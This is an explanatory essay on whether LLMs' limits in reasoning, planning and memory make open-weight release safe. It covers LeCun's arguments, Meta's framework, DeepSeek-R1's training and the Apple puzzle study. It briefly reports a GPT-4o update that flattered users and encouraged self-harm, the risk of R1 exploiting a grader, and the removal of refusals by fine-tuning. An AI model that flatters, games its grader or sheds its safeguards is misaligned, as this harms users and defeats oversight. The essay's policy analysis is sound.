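# Do large language models reason, plan and remember well enough to make open release risky?

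## What publishing a model's weights changes, and which abilities are in question

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of text, and whenever a prediction is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the program. These numbers, called weights, contain what the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. Some companies keep the weights private, so outsiders can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, only through the developer's service or a licensed host. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama models and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

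A developer cannot take back published weights, so researchers and governments argue about which models are too dangerous to publish. One position is that the fears are overblown because language models cannot properly reason, plan or keep memories. This would make open release safe from misuse only if three premises hold. First, the models must actually lack these abilities. Second, serious misuse must require the model itself to have them, with no way for the user or other software to supply them instead. Third, the model must still lack them after release, even though anyone who downloads it can modify it.

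### The model and the software around it

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Anything outside it, such as the opening of a very long conversation, doesn't affect the answer. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, and a new session starts with an empty window, so nothing the user explained in an earlier session carries over.

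Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further, usually on far less data than the original training used. It can add a skill, such as drafting medical notes. Developers also use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who has the weights can use it to remove those refusals.

A scaffold is ordinary software around the model. It can connect the model to a web browser, run the code that the model writes, and save notes to a file and put them back into the context window later. It also calls the model repeatedly until a job is finished. A model that takes actions towards a goal over many steps in this way is an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with guidance from over 100 experts, lists memory among the tools that developers give to agents, along with browsers and a computer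 interface. So whether a system can remember may depend on whether the model has a scaffold.

People often call open-weight models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that many such releases leave out the training data or the full code. Outsiders cannot rebuild these models from scratch, but they can run and modify them using the weights, so the omissions do little to prevent misuse.

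### Reasoning, planning and persistent memory

"Reason," "plan" and "remember" have loose meanings in ordinary speech, which causes much of the disagreement about what models can do. Each word needs a testable definition.

Reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate steps that the model works out for the problem at hand. People do this when they split a restaurant bill after one friend drank no wine and another left before dessert. The bill is new, so nobody can recall the answer. Testers can check a model's reasoning by writing new problems, changing the numbers and adding an irrelevant detail, then seeing whether the answers stay right. Developers now train some models to write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. Bengio and colleagues credit these systems with large gains in mathematics and science, but also note that the chains can be irrelevant or repetitive. The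 written steps are therefore weak evidence of reasoning, and scores on new problems are better evidence.

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal, and revising it when steps fail. For example, a cook with one oven may have to prepare a roast and a cake at different temperatures and serve both at eight. If the oven breaks at seven, the cook needs another plan. Researchers can test a model by giving it the starting state, the permitted actions and the goal, then carrying out the sequence it proposes to see whether it reaches the goal. They can then make a step fail and ask for a new plan. Bengio and colleagues define "autonomous planning" more demandingly, as developing and executing multi-step strategies with little or no human guidance. Less ability is enough when a person checks and repairs the model's plan.

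Persistent memory means keeping what was learned in one session for use in later ones. For example, a colleague who hears on Monday that a client cannot eat nuts can book a suitable restaurant on Thursday without a reminder. To test a model for this, a tester states a fact in one session, then sets a task that depends on it in a new session. A long context window does not help the model pass, because it starts each session empty. A model with a scaffold that saves notes might pass easily, so testers need to report whether they allowed one.

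### What the developer gives up

Every request to a closed model passes through computers that the developer or a licensed host controls. The company can check traffic for signs of abuse, filter the model's inputs and outputs, and ban users. It can also correct the model for everyone at once, or withdraw it.

None of this applies once someone downloads the weights and runs them on their own machine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the earlier version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. Its open-weight gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written, and OpenAI has no comparable way to recall those copies. A developer can ship filters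 with open weights, but users can switch them off. Licence terms are also hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbids.

Some obstacles to misuse remain outside the model. Websites that distribute weights can delete a copy, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual misusers but a poor one for determined ones. Commercial services that host open-weight models know which model each customer runs, so a developer can try to arrange monitoring with them. The largest models also need expensive hardware and expertise, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, see the risk from frontier open-weight models as concentrated among well-resourced actors. (Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes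 weights itself, wrote the framework jointly.) But they caution that one skilled team can strip out the refusals and upload the result, which ordinary users can then download and run without modifying anything. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

Released weights retain the effects of everything the developer did during training. That includes the training to refuse, which Tse and colleagues describe as the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. Training the model on a small number of harmful examples can undo it, and an attacker can get the model itself to write them. If the developer removes hazardous material from the training data, the model never learns it, so a later user has no suppressed knowledge to recover. According to Bengio and colleagues, such filtering can be ten times more effective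 at preventing harmful fine-tuning than defences that developers add after training.

This is the best technical support for the idea that a missing ability stays missing, but a user can look up the missing facts and paste them into the context window. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for whole domains of science and engineering but not for simpler tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. They leave open whether it can work where the harmful skill and the useful one are nearly the same, as with attacking and defending computers. Reasoning and planning look like an extreme case of this, since almost every legitimate use draws on them.

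Closed models can also lose their refusals, as researchers have shown by fine-tuning them through paid services that some developers offer. The fair comparison is therefore between imperfect controls on closed models and almost none on open-weight ones. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* covers joint guidance in which Microsoft and NVIDIA argue that openness alone does not determine how risky a system is, because the organisation running an open-weight model can supply the controls itself. A bank can do that, but a criminal who downloads the same model will not add controls to it.

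### What users gain

The same loss of control makes open weights useful. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. Users can also run a model without an internet connection and adapt it to a language that large developers neglect.

Open weights also spare people the cost of training. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training Meta's Llama 2 models took about $6 million of computing at February 2024 rental prices. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads the weights pays only to run or adapt the model.

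Open release helps researchers partly because nobody can take the model away. Companies regularly retire closed models, which prevents other scientists from repeating experiments that used them. Some work needs the weights themselves, such as research into how a model computes its answers. Other work needs a model without safety filters. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech that most closed models would have suppressed. They also note that tracing a model's biases to their source requires the training data, which most open releases do not include.

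Bengio and colleagues judge that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. The main question is then which models are too weak, and for which tasks.

### Misuse and marginal risk

Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses a model to bring about, such as a thief having a model write a fraudulent email. If an office assistant built on a model accidentally deletes a company's files while tidying a folder, Bengio and colleagues class the harm as a malfunction. The question about open release here concerns misuse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than closed release does.

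An open-weight model that can do something harmful does not necessarily add risk, because people could often do the same thing already. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond what closed models and older technology such as web search already allow. In their procedure, the analyst first specifies who would do what, and with which resources. The analyst then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place, before looking for evidence that open models add to that risk. Finally, the analyst estimates how easily defences could adapt and states the assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, six were incomplete. They stress that this does not make the six studies wrong, but the studies do not on their own show an increase in risk.

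They also assessed the marginal risk of two threats. They found it low for the automated search for security holes in software, since attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use models too. They found it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because fine-tuned open image models let people without skill produce pictures of a chosen person, and the software already ran on ordinary laptops. Both assessments date from February 2024. The one on security holes assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and a stronger generation of models could change that.

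The main objection is that the baseline moves. Once a developer publishes a model, it becomes one of the "existing models" against which analysts judge the next. Both Bengio and colleagues and Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can then add up to a large one, even if each release looks acceptable on its own. If, for example, each release raised some risk by a tenth over the previous level, ten releases would raise it to about 2.6 times its starting level.

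Marginal risk is still useful to a developer deciding whether to release one model, because withholding it prevents little if an equally capable model is already on the internet. But it doesn't measure how much risk has built up. That also requires comparison with a fixed baseline, which the method permits, since Kapoor and colleagues allow baselines other than the status quo. Comparing an open model with a closed one of equal ability can also mislead, because the closed model comes with monitoring and bans that the open copy lacks. Such a closed model will often exist, since Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones.

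### A project of five steps

How much an ability adds to risk depends on where a harmful project is likely to fail. In an invented example, a project has five steps and succeeds only if all of them do. Without a model, someone has a 0.1 chance of completing the third step and a 0.9 chance of completing each of the others. These are the chances once the earlier steps have succeeded, so the chance of completing the whole project is the product of all five, or about 0.07.

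| What a model changes | Chances of the five steps | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | about 0.07 |
| Raises the weak step to 0.5 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | about 0.33 |
| Makes one strong step certain | 1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | about 0.07 |
| Makes all four strong steps certain | 1, 1, 0.1, 1, 1 | 0.10 |

Raising a step's chance of success from p to q multiplies the overall chance by q/p. Since no chance exceeds 1, the overall chance can rise by a factor of at most 1/p, which is 10 for the weak step and about 1.1 for a strong one. An ability therefore matters most when it helps with the weakest step. Tse and colleagues likewise tell developers to look for "bottleneck capabilities", the ones whose presence or absence most directly decides whether a harm can happen.

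A model can help someone with the weak step even if it is not good at that step. If the person can try repeatedly, and each attempt independently has a 0.1 chance of working, then seven attempts give about a 0.52 chance that at least one works. Software that makes attempts easy to repeat may therefore help as much as software that makes each one more likely to work. This holds only where a failed attempt uses little time or money and does not alert anyone.

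Suppose the weak step is a piece of specialist knowledge, and the person plans well and keeps a notebook. A model that has the knowledge but cannot plan or remember could still take the project from 0.07 to 0.33. If the weak step is planning a long operation, the same model adds almost nothing. Which step is weak is a factual question, and the answer differs between crimes. For biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve access to the necessary information compared with the internet alone, and suspected that finding information might not be the hard part.

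## Meta's Llama releases and the claim that language models cannot plan

Yann LeCun, one of the best-known critics of language models' abilities, also helped to get Meta's Llama models released. He was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. According to GZERO Media, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sided with LeCun over whether to release the first Llama, which came out in February 2023. Llama 2 followed in July. LeCun later said in a conference interview, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), that he had been a vocal advocate of opening Llama, though not the only one inside the company.

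He was therefore telling the public that language models were badly limited while urging his employer to give them away. He came close to saying that the models of early 2024 were safe to publish because they could not plan, but he based most of his case for openness on other arguments.

### The four missing abilities

LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, told the US Senate's intelligence committee that language models had "limited abilities to reason". In March 2024 he listed four things that intelligent systems need: understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says that language models can do none of these, or only "in a very primitive way". That May he told the *Financial Times* that the models "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term" and cannot plan hierarchically, according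 to Slashdot's *Meta AI Chief Says Large Language Models Will Not Reach Human Intelligence* (2024). In October he gave the *Wall Street Journal* the same list and, as TechSpot reported, ranked the models below a house cat.

These statements differ in strength. A model that cannot plan at all is no use to someone who needs a plan, but a primitive planner may be enough for someone who can spot and fix its mistakes. By July 2025 LeCun was making a milder claim, telling the conference that the models could not do the four things "to the extent that we'd like". He kept saying that the models were useful, and he judged them throughout against human-level intelligence, whereas a criminal needs only a model that is capable enough for the job.

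He gave a different argument for each ability. On reasoning, he argued that a model does a fixed amount of computation, C, for each token it produces, so an answer of n tokens gets about n × C. A one-word answer gets C however hard the question is, whereas people think longer about harder questions. But if the model first writes 1,000 tokens of working, its one-word answer has roughly 1,000 times as much computation behind it. Models trained to write out a chain of thought do this, and DeepSeek later fine-tuned some Llama models to do it too.

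In the interview that Digital Watch reproduces, LeCun replied that people do most of their thinking in their heads, using a mental model of the situation, and don't need to write it down. He allowed an exception for mathematics and perhaps for coding. The possible exception for coding matters here because breaking into computers largely involves reading and writing code.

His standard example of planning is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. The traveller splits it into getting to the airport and catching a plane. Getting to the airport means finding a taxi, which means going down to the street, which means standing up and walking to the lift, and so on down to individual muscle movements. Nobody could work all this out in advance, since the traveller doesn't know how bad the traffic will be. People plan roughly at the top, start moving, and fill in or change the details as they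 go. LeCun said in March 2024 that nobody knew how to train a system to learn these levels for itself. (He also argued that errors multiply as an answer gets longer, a claim that belongs with the formal planning tests.)

Many harmful projects would require less of a model than the example does. A person who uses a model to plan a fraud can stand up and find the lift without help, so the model only needs to handle the levels of planning that the person can't.

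LeCun's argument about the physical world compares quantities of data. He put a large model's training text at about 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At his figure of 20 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, that comes to about 1.15 × 10^15 bytes, nearly 60 times as much. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, a post on the forum LessWrong, checked these numbers and found another estimate for the optic nerve that was about ten times lower, which would reduce the ratio to about six. The number of bytes also doesn't measure how much can be learned from them. Even if LeCun is right, the comparison helps to explain why language models can't load a dishwasher but is much less relevant to work done by typing commands.

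LeCun said less about memory than about reasoning or planning. He told TIME in January 2024 that part of the human brain serves as working memory and that language models have nothing like it. Working memory holds what a person needs for the current task, and a context window does a similar job. Two months later, his list included persistent memory, which is different from working memory.

### What he inferred about misuse

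LeCun argued that open models posed little risk because their abilities were limited. When TIME asked him about people misusing open models, he cited a new study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He said it had found that existing models did not make it any easier to devise recipes for biological weapons. He said this was because the models were "really not that smart". In his view, they could roughly repeat what was in their public training data but could not invent anything, so an attacker could get the same material from Google.

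This claim is about marginal risk. It rests on the idea that models cannot invent, and doesn't depend on whether they can plan or have persistent memory. It also goes further than the RAND study, which found no statistically significant difference between the attack plans of teams with a model and those of teams with only the internet. A small trial can easily miss a modest effect.

Two months later he added a better argument, which *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* quotes at length. He said that having instructions for a weapon is very different from building one. Even with precise instructions for a rocket engine, he said, a team of 50 experienced engineers would blow up a dozen before one worked. He thought chemical and biological weapons also require practical expertise that a language model cannot supply.

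If he is right about that, lack of practical skill is the main obstacle, and a model that helps only with the other steps adds little to the chance of success. Researchers can test this by giving novices a model and watching them work in a laboratory. But the argument covers only crimes that involve difficult physical work, so it doesn't apply to breaking into a company's network.

He did not extend his reassurance to future systems, which he told TIME "are a different story." His argument for openness there was that if everyone shares the technology, progress is as fast as possible, and the people defending society stay ahead of those attacking it. He summed this up as "my good AI against your bad AI". The argument assumes that defenders will put new models to use at least as quickly as attackers do, and his only evidence for that was a general history of measures and countermeasures.

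He also expected the Llama models themselves to improve. When Fridman asked in March 2024 about the future of Llama and open source at Meta, LeCun looked forward to later generations that could plan and understood how the world works. He couldn't say when the research would reach the product. Because he looked forward to open models that could plan, he probably wasn't relying on the absence of planning to make them safe.

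Other people have tied LeCun's optimism more closely to the limits of language models. Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, who interviewed him at the 2025 conference, suggested that it stemmed from his belief that language models would never become all-powerful, and LeCun agreed. The LessWrong post concludes that his other views make more sense if one accepts that today's kind of model will not lead to superintelligence. Both were discussing his general outlook on AI. The narrower argument, that a model is safe to publish because it cannot plan or remember, is a reconstruction from his technical claims and his support for release.

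In his *Financial Times* interview, Yann LeCun called language models "intrinsically unsafe" because they answer accurately only if they have had the right training data. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a talk he gave in Paris in February 2025, in which he asked for systems that are controllable and safe by design and contrasted them with language models, which developers try to make safe by fine-tuning. The contrast is greater for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it again.

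LeCun has since left Meta to build a different kind of AI at his own company, AMI Labs. It is working on "world models", which are meant to learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of actions. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he still considered language models a dead end. A year earlier, he had complained that this phrase left out his qualification that they are a dead end for reaching human-level AI.

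In September 2026 LeCun spoke at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, shortly after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for a slower race to build the most advanced models. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that LeCun questioned whether language models could endanger humanity, on the grounds that their abilities are very limited. The following month, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he had called Amodei "deluded".

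Here he does argue directly that the models' limits make them safe, but the danger he dismisses is human extinction. A model far from capable of causing extinction could still help a gang extort money from a hospital. His 2026 statements therefore don't settle whether such a model's weights would be safe to publish.

### His other reasons for openness

LeCun wants open models mainly for political reasons. He expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants one day, and he thinks it would be dangerous for a few companies to control those assistants. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he called this concentration of power "a much bigger danger than everything else". He said the French government would not accept three companies on the American West Coast controlling what its citizens read. With open models, people in any country can build assistants that suit their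 own language and values. He compared the need for a variety of assistants with the need for a varied press.

This argument grows stronger as models become more capable, because control over AI then matters more. Someone persuaded by it would want the strongest models to be open, whereas the argument that models lack certain abilities can only justify opening weak ones. Both arguments support the open release of Llama 2, but they could support opposite decisions about a later model.

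He also argued that openness makes software safer because more people look for faults in it. He told the Senate committee that much of the internet runs on open-source software and that he expected AI to become shared infrastructure of the same kind. When Thompson asked in 2025 whether there was evidence that openness makes AI safer, LeCun mentioned the many academic safety studies that were possible only because researchers could run and modify open models.

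That is good evidence that openness helps research, but it doesn't show that openness reduces harm. The comparison with software also fails for misuse. When a volunteer finds a security flaw in an open-source web server, the maintainers publish a fix, and the server owners have good reason to install it. If a researcher finds that an open model will help with fraud, Meta can publish a corrected version, but a fraudster will keep using the old one.

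The remaining reasons for openness were economic and did not bear on the size of the risk. LeCun told the senators that shared models would save businesses the cost of building their own and would help the United States develop AI faster than its rivals. He told Fridman that giving away the underlying model did not hurt Meta's income because the company already had a huge base of users and customers to serve. Meta could also buy the best applications that other people built on Llama.

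### What would count against each premise

The argument for safe release needs three premises: models lack the ability to reason, plan and remember well, serious misuse requires the model itself to have these abilities, and abilities missing at release stay missing. LeCun asserted the first many times. He came close to the second only when he discussed weapons, where he said the model could not supply practical expertise. He did not defend the third, and he expected later Llama models to gain the abilities.

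LeCun told TIME that models "can't plan anything other than things they've been trained on", so solving a well-known puzzle is weak evidence against the first premise. Stronger evidence would be a model that made working plans for unfamiliar tasks, or one that used a fact from an earlier session without help from a scaffold.

No number of successes can refute the claim that models reason or plan only in a "primitive" way, because "primitive" has no defined threshold. It is more useful to ask whether a model is good enough at a particular harmful task. The answer can vary by task, so a model might fail a hard planning test and still plan a burglary well enough.

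The second premise fails if people do serious harm with a model that lacks the abilities, because they or their software supply what is missing. The most direct evidence would be a real attack in which investigators could establish who chose the targets, who decided the order of the steps and where the notes were kept. Controlled trials can also test the premise. If people with a model that plans badly still do much better at a dangerous task than people without it, the model did not need to plan well to help them. If they do no better, the result would support the premise for that task, provided the trial was large enough to detect a difference.

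The third premise can only be tested with evidence about weights that are already public. The premise would fail if someone fine-tuned a downloaded model to do something it previously couldn't, or if the same unchanged weights did much better with a better scaffold. A stronger successor would not refute it, because the developer can still keep that model closed. Successors do show how soon a policy based on present weaknesses may go out of date.

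If a premise were false, the models' missing abilities would not be enough to show whether open release is a mistake. Release could still be justified, because a model might add little to what criminals can already do, or its benefits might outweigh the harm.

### The early dispute over open release

At the Senate hearing in September 2023, the committee's chairman, Mark Warner, compared LeCun's talk of "democratizing access" with the early promises of social media companies, which had put off setting up guardrails. LeCun answered that the models released so far were basic infrastructure that people had to adapt for any particular use. In Tech Policy Press's transcript, another witness, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, accepted open source for basic infrastructure but was less convinced about specific powerful models. He preferred OpenAI's arrangement for ChatGPT, in which researchers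 can work with the model through an online service and the company sets rules for its use.

LeCun's fellow prize-winners were more worried. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a Senate forum that December that AI was advancing at an accelerating rate. He recalled that GPT-2, the most advanced model of 2019, could not reliably count to ten. Three months later LeCun himself said that models could pass the bar exam but still couldn't learn to drive. Bengio's example shows how quickly a list of things that language models can't do may become outdated, though it doesn't show that anyone could give a downloaded copy of GPT-2 the abilities of later models.

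Hinton has compared publishing the weights of large models to letting people buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American electronics chain. The comparison shows how worried he is, but it depends on the models being extremely dangerous, which is the point in dispute.

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made a more careful case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They agreed that open-source development had brought large benefits in software and in most of AI, but worried that some models likely to arrive soon might be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. For those models they recommended other ways to get some of the same benefits, such as releasing a model in stages and giving outside researchers controlled access. Their argument requires only a real chance that later models could do serious harm, even if the models of 2023 could not reason or plan well. LeCun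 himself had said that future systems were a different matter.

His reply to Hinton and Bengio was mostly about what their warnings would lead to. *Regulate Us!*, an online discussion thread, reproduces a message in which he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would protect their companies. He told the scientists raising the alarm that they were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research. If those people succeeded, he wrote, a small number of companies would control AI, which he considered a catastrophe. He added that the vast majority of academics favoured open research and that very few believed the doomsday scenarios.

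This is a serious objection to banning open models. It is weaker against Seger and colleagues' proposal, which would restrict only the most dangerous ones, and it doesn't address whether a particular model would help a particular kind of criminal. LeCun had already told the Senate that not every model "can or should be open sourced". So both sides accepted that some models should stay closed, but disagreed about how soon such models would arrive and who should identify them.

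### Where Meta drew the line

In April 2024, as Meta released the first Llama 3 models, Zuckerberg also accepted a limit on open release. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he favoured open source but had not promised to publish everything. If there were a qualitative change in what a model could do, and Meta thought releasing it would be irresponsible, the company would keep it closed. He did not define such a change, so it is unclear whether a model that learned to plan would have qualified.

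He made his full case for openness that July in a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. His reasons were partly commercial, since Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed model and selling access to models was not its main business. On misuse, he wrote that the starting point should be whether a model helps people do more harm than they could with information they can quickly find through a search engine. He also expected governments and large institutions, which can afford more computing power, to keep small groups of criminals in check as long as everyone had similar models. Neither argument about misuse depends on the models being unable to reason, plan or remember.

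By July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg was more cautious. In a letter about "personal superintelligence", he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced. Meta still publishes some weights. Its newer Muse line, which began with Muse Spark in April 2026, includes the open-weight model Muse Glimmer.

Meta had set out a more definite test in its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025. The company listed catastrophes that a model might help to cause, such as the spread of biological weapons to people with little skill, or fraud large enough to do widespread economic damage. It then described how each could happen and assessed how much a given model would contribute. If a model would significantly help someone cause one of these catastrophes, Meta classed the risk as high and would not release the model until it had reduced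 the risk. If the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta could not prevent this, it classed the risk as critical and would stop development.

This scheme sets no threshold for planning or persistent memory. Some of the outcomes do involve autonomy, such as an automated attack that breaks into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish. To carry that out, a model would probably need some ability to plan, or a scaffold that planned for it. But for the biological outcomes, a model that could not plan at all would still count as high risk if its knowledge gave an unskilled person enough help. Under Meta's own test, therefore, a model that lacks these abilities can still be open to serious misuse. Meta has to judge how much help is "significant", and for open weights it has to get that right before releasing them.

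## DeepSeek-R1: reasoning in a model anyone can download

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model it had trained to work through hard problems in writing before answering. DeepSeek also fine-tuned several smaller models from other companies, including some of Meta's Llama models, to do the same, and published those models too. R1 is evidence on whether language models can reason, and the smaller models test the premise that a model released without an ability will continue to lack it.

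### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model trained only to predict the next token in web pages and e-books. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how the company developed the model's reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

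Their first version, R1-Zero, went through the same cycle 10,400 times:

1. The model received 32 problems in mathematics, coding or logic whose answers a program could check.
2. It wrote 16 attempts at each problem, with the working first and the answer after it.
3. A program scored each attempt. It compared a mathematical answer with the known one, or ran a piece of code on test cases. An attempt also earned a reward for putting the working and the answer in the required places.
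4. The training procedure adjusted the weights to make attempts that beat the average for their problem more likely, and the others less likely.

Nobody gave R1-Zero worked solutions to copy at this stage, and the program never judged the working itself.

The size of each adjustment depends on how unusual a success is. An attempt with reward r counts for (r − m)/s, where m is the average of the 16 attempts' rewards and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the layout is always correct. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each right attempt counts for +1.73 and each wrong one for −0.58. If only one is right, it counts for +3.87. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a model that can already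 solve some of the problems occasionally.

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing rarely works. The model's score on the 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%, far above the average human competitor's.

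The answers also grew longer, although the program did not reward length. R1-Zero began writing hundreds or thousands of tokens of working, in which it checked earlier steps and tried other approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. After 8,200 cycles the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer to about 65,000 tokens, and both the scores and the typical length jumped. Writing more tokens lets a model do more computation on a problem, which gets around LeCun's limit of a fixed amount per token.

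R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base, fine-tuned it on thousands of readable examples, and repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek then had the model write many answers, kept the best, and combined them with examples of other tasks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) puts the total at about 800,000 examples. DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on this collection and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

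The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 74.4% for o1, the closed OpenAI model that had made this approach famous. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, o1 scored 77.3%, and people with doctorates in the relevant subjects scored 69.7%. These were among the best results of early 2025, but newer models have since passed them.

R1 improved less where answers were slow or difficult to check. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each test took so long to run, and it reported no huge gain over its earlier V3 model on those tasks. It also avoided using another AI model to grade reasoning problems, because R1 might have learned to exploit the grader's mistakes instead of solving the problems. Reinforcement learning also suits some criminal tasks better than others, because a program can check whether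 an attack on a test computer succeeds but can't easily tell whether a fraudulent letter would convince its victim.

### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

High scores on a competition do not prove that a model worked out its answers. The AIME 2024 problems were public well before DeepSeek released R1, so copies may have reached the training data despite the company's efforts to filter them out. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found reason to suspect this, because the models they tested did worse on the 2025 competition than on the 2024 one, while people did better on the 2025 one.

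The Apple researchers used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two groups of pieces along a line. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. Software checked every move in the models' solutions.

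They tested R1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" turned on, OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings, and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. For comparison, they also ran Claude without thinking and DeepSeek-V3. Each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

Tower of Hanoi shows how quickly solutions to the puzzles get longer. The player may move only the top disc of a stack and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player first moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, then moves the largest disc, then puts the smaller ones back on top. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. The minimum for n discs is 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1 for one disc, 3 for two, 7 for three and 1,023 for ten.

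On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds solved almost none of the large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy started to collapse at seven or eight discs, and R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disc puzzles before collapsing at nine. The collapse came sooner in Checker Jumping, at four pieces of each colour (24 moves), and in River Crossing, at three pairs of people (11 moves).

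Some of the failures are hard to reconcile with sound reasoning. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models' accuracy collapsed, the models began to write out less of their reasoning, even though they had plenty of room left. Giving them the correct procedure and asking them only to follow it did not help. Claude could solve a 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time but failed the 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, so models had seen fewer examples. That would fit LeCun's view that models can plan only what they have been trained on.

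The paper concludes that the models fail to develop general problem-solving that holds up beyond a certain complexity, which is a narrower claim than its title. It does not show that they cannot reason on smaller problems, where the extra working clearly improved results.

### Output limits, impossible puzzles and later tests

Critics objected within days. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment drafted largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Under the rules, six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, yet the software marked every model's answer to these puzzles as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues later limited their River Crossing analysis to fewer than six pairs, but replied that their finding still held because most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs,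 which is solvable.

Lawsen's second objection was that models run out of room to write. At about 10 tokens a move, a 12-disc solution takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, but a 13-disc solution takes about 82,000. As Lawsen acknowledged, the limit cannot explain a collapse at eight or nine discs. Lawsen argued instead that models stop early by choice, and quoted one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight discs the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and a choice to keep the answer short does not explain a wrong move.

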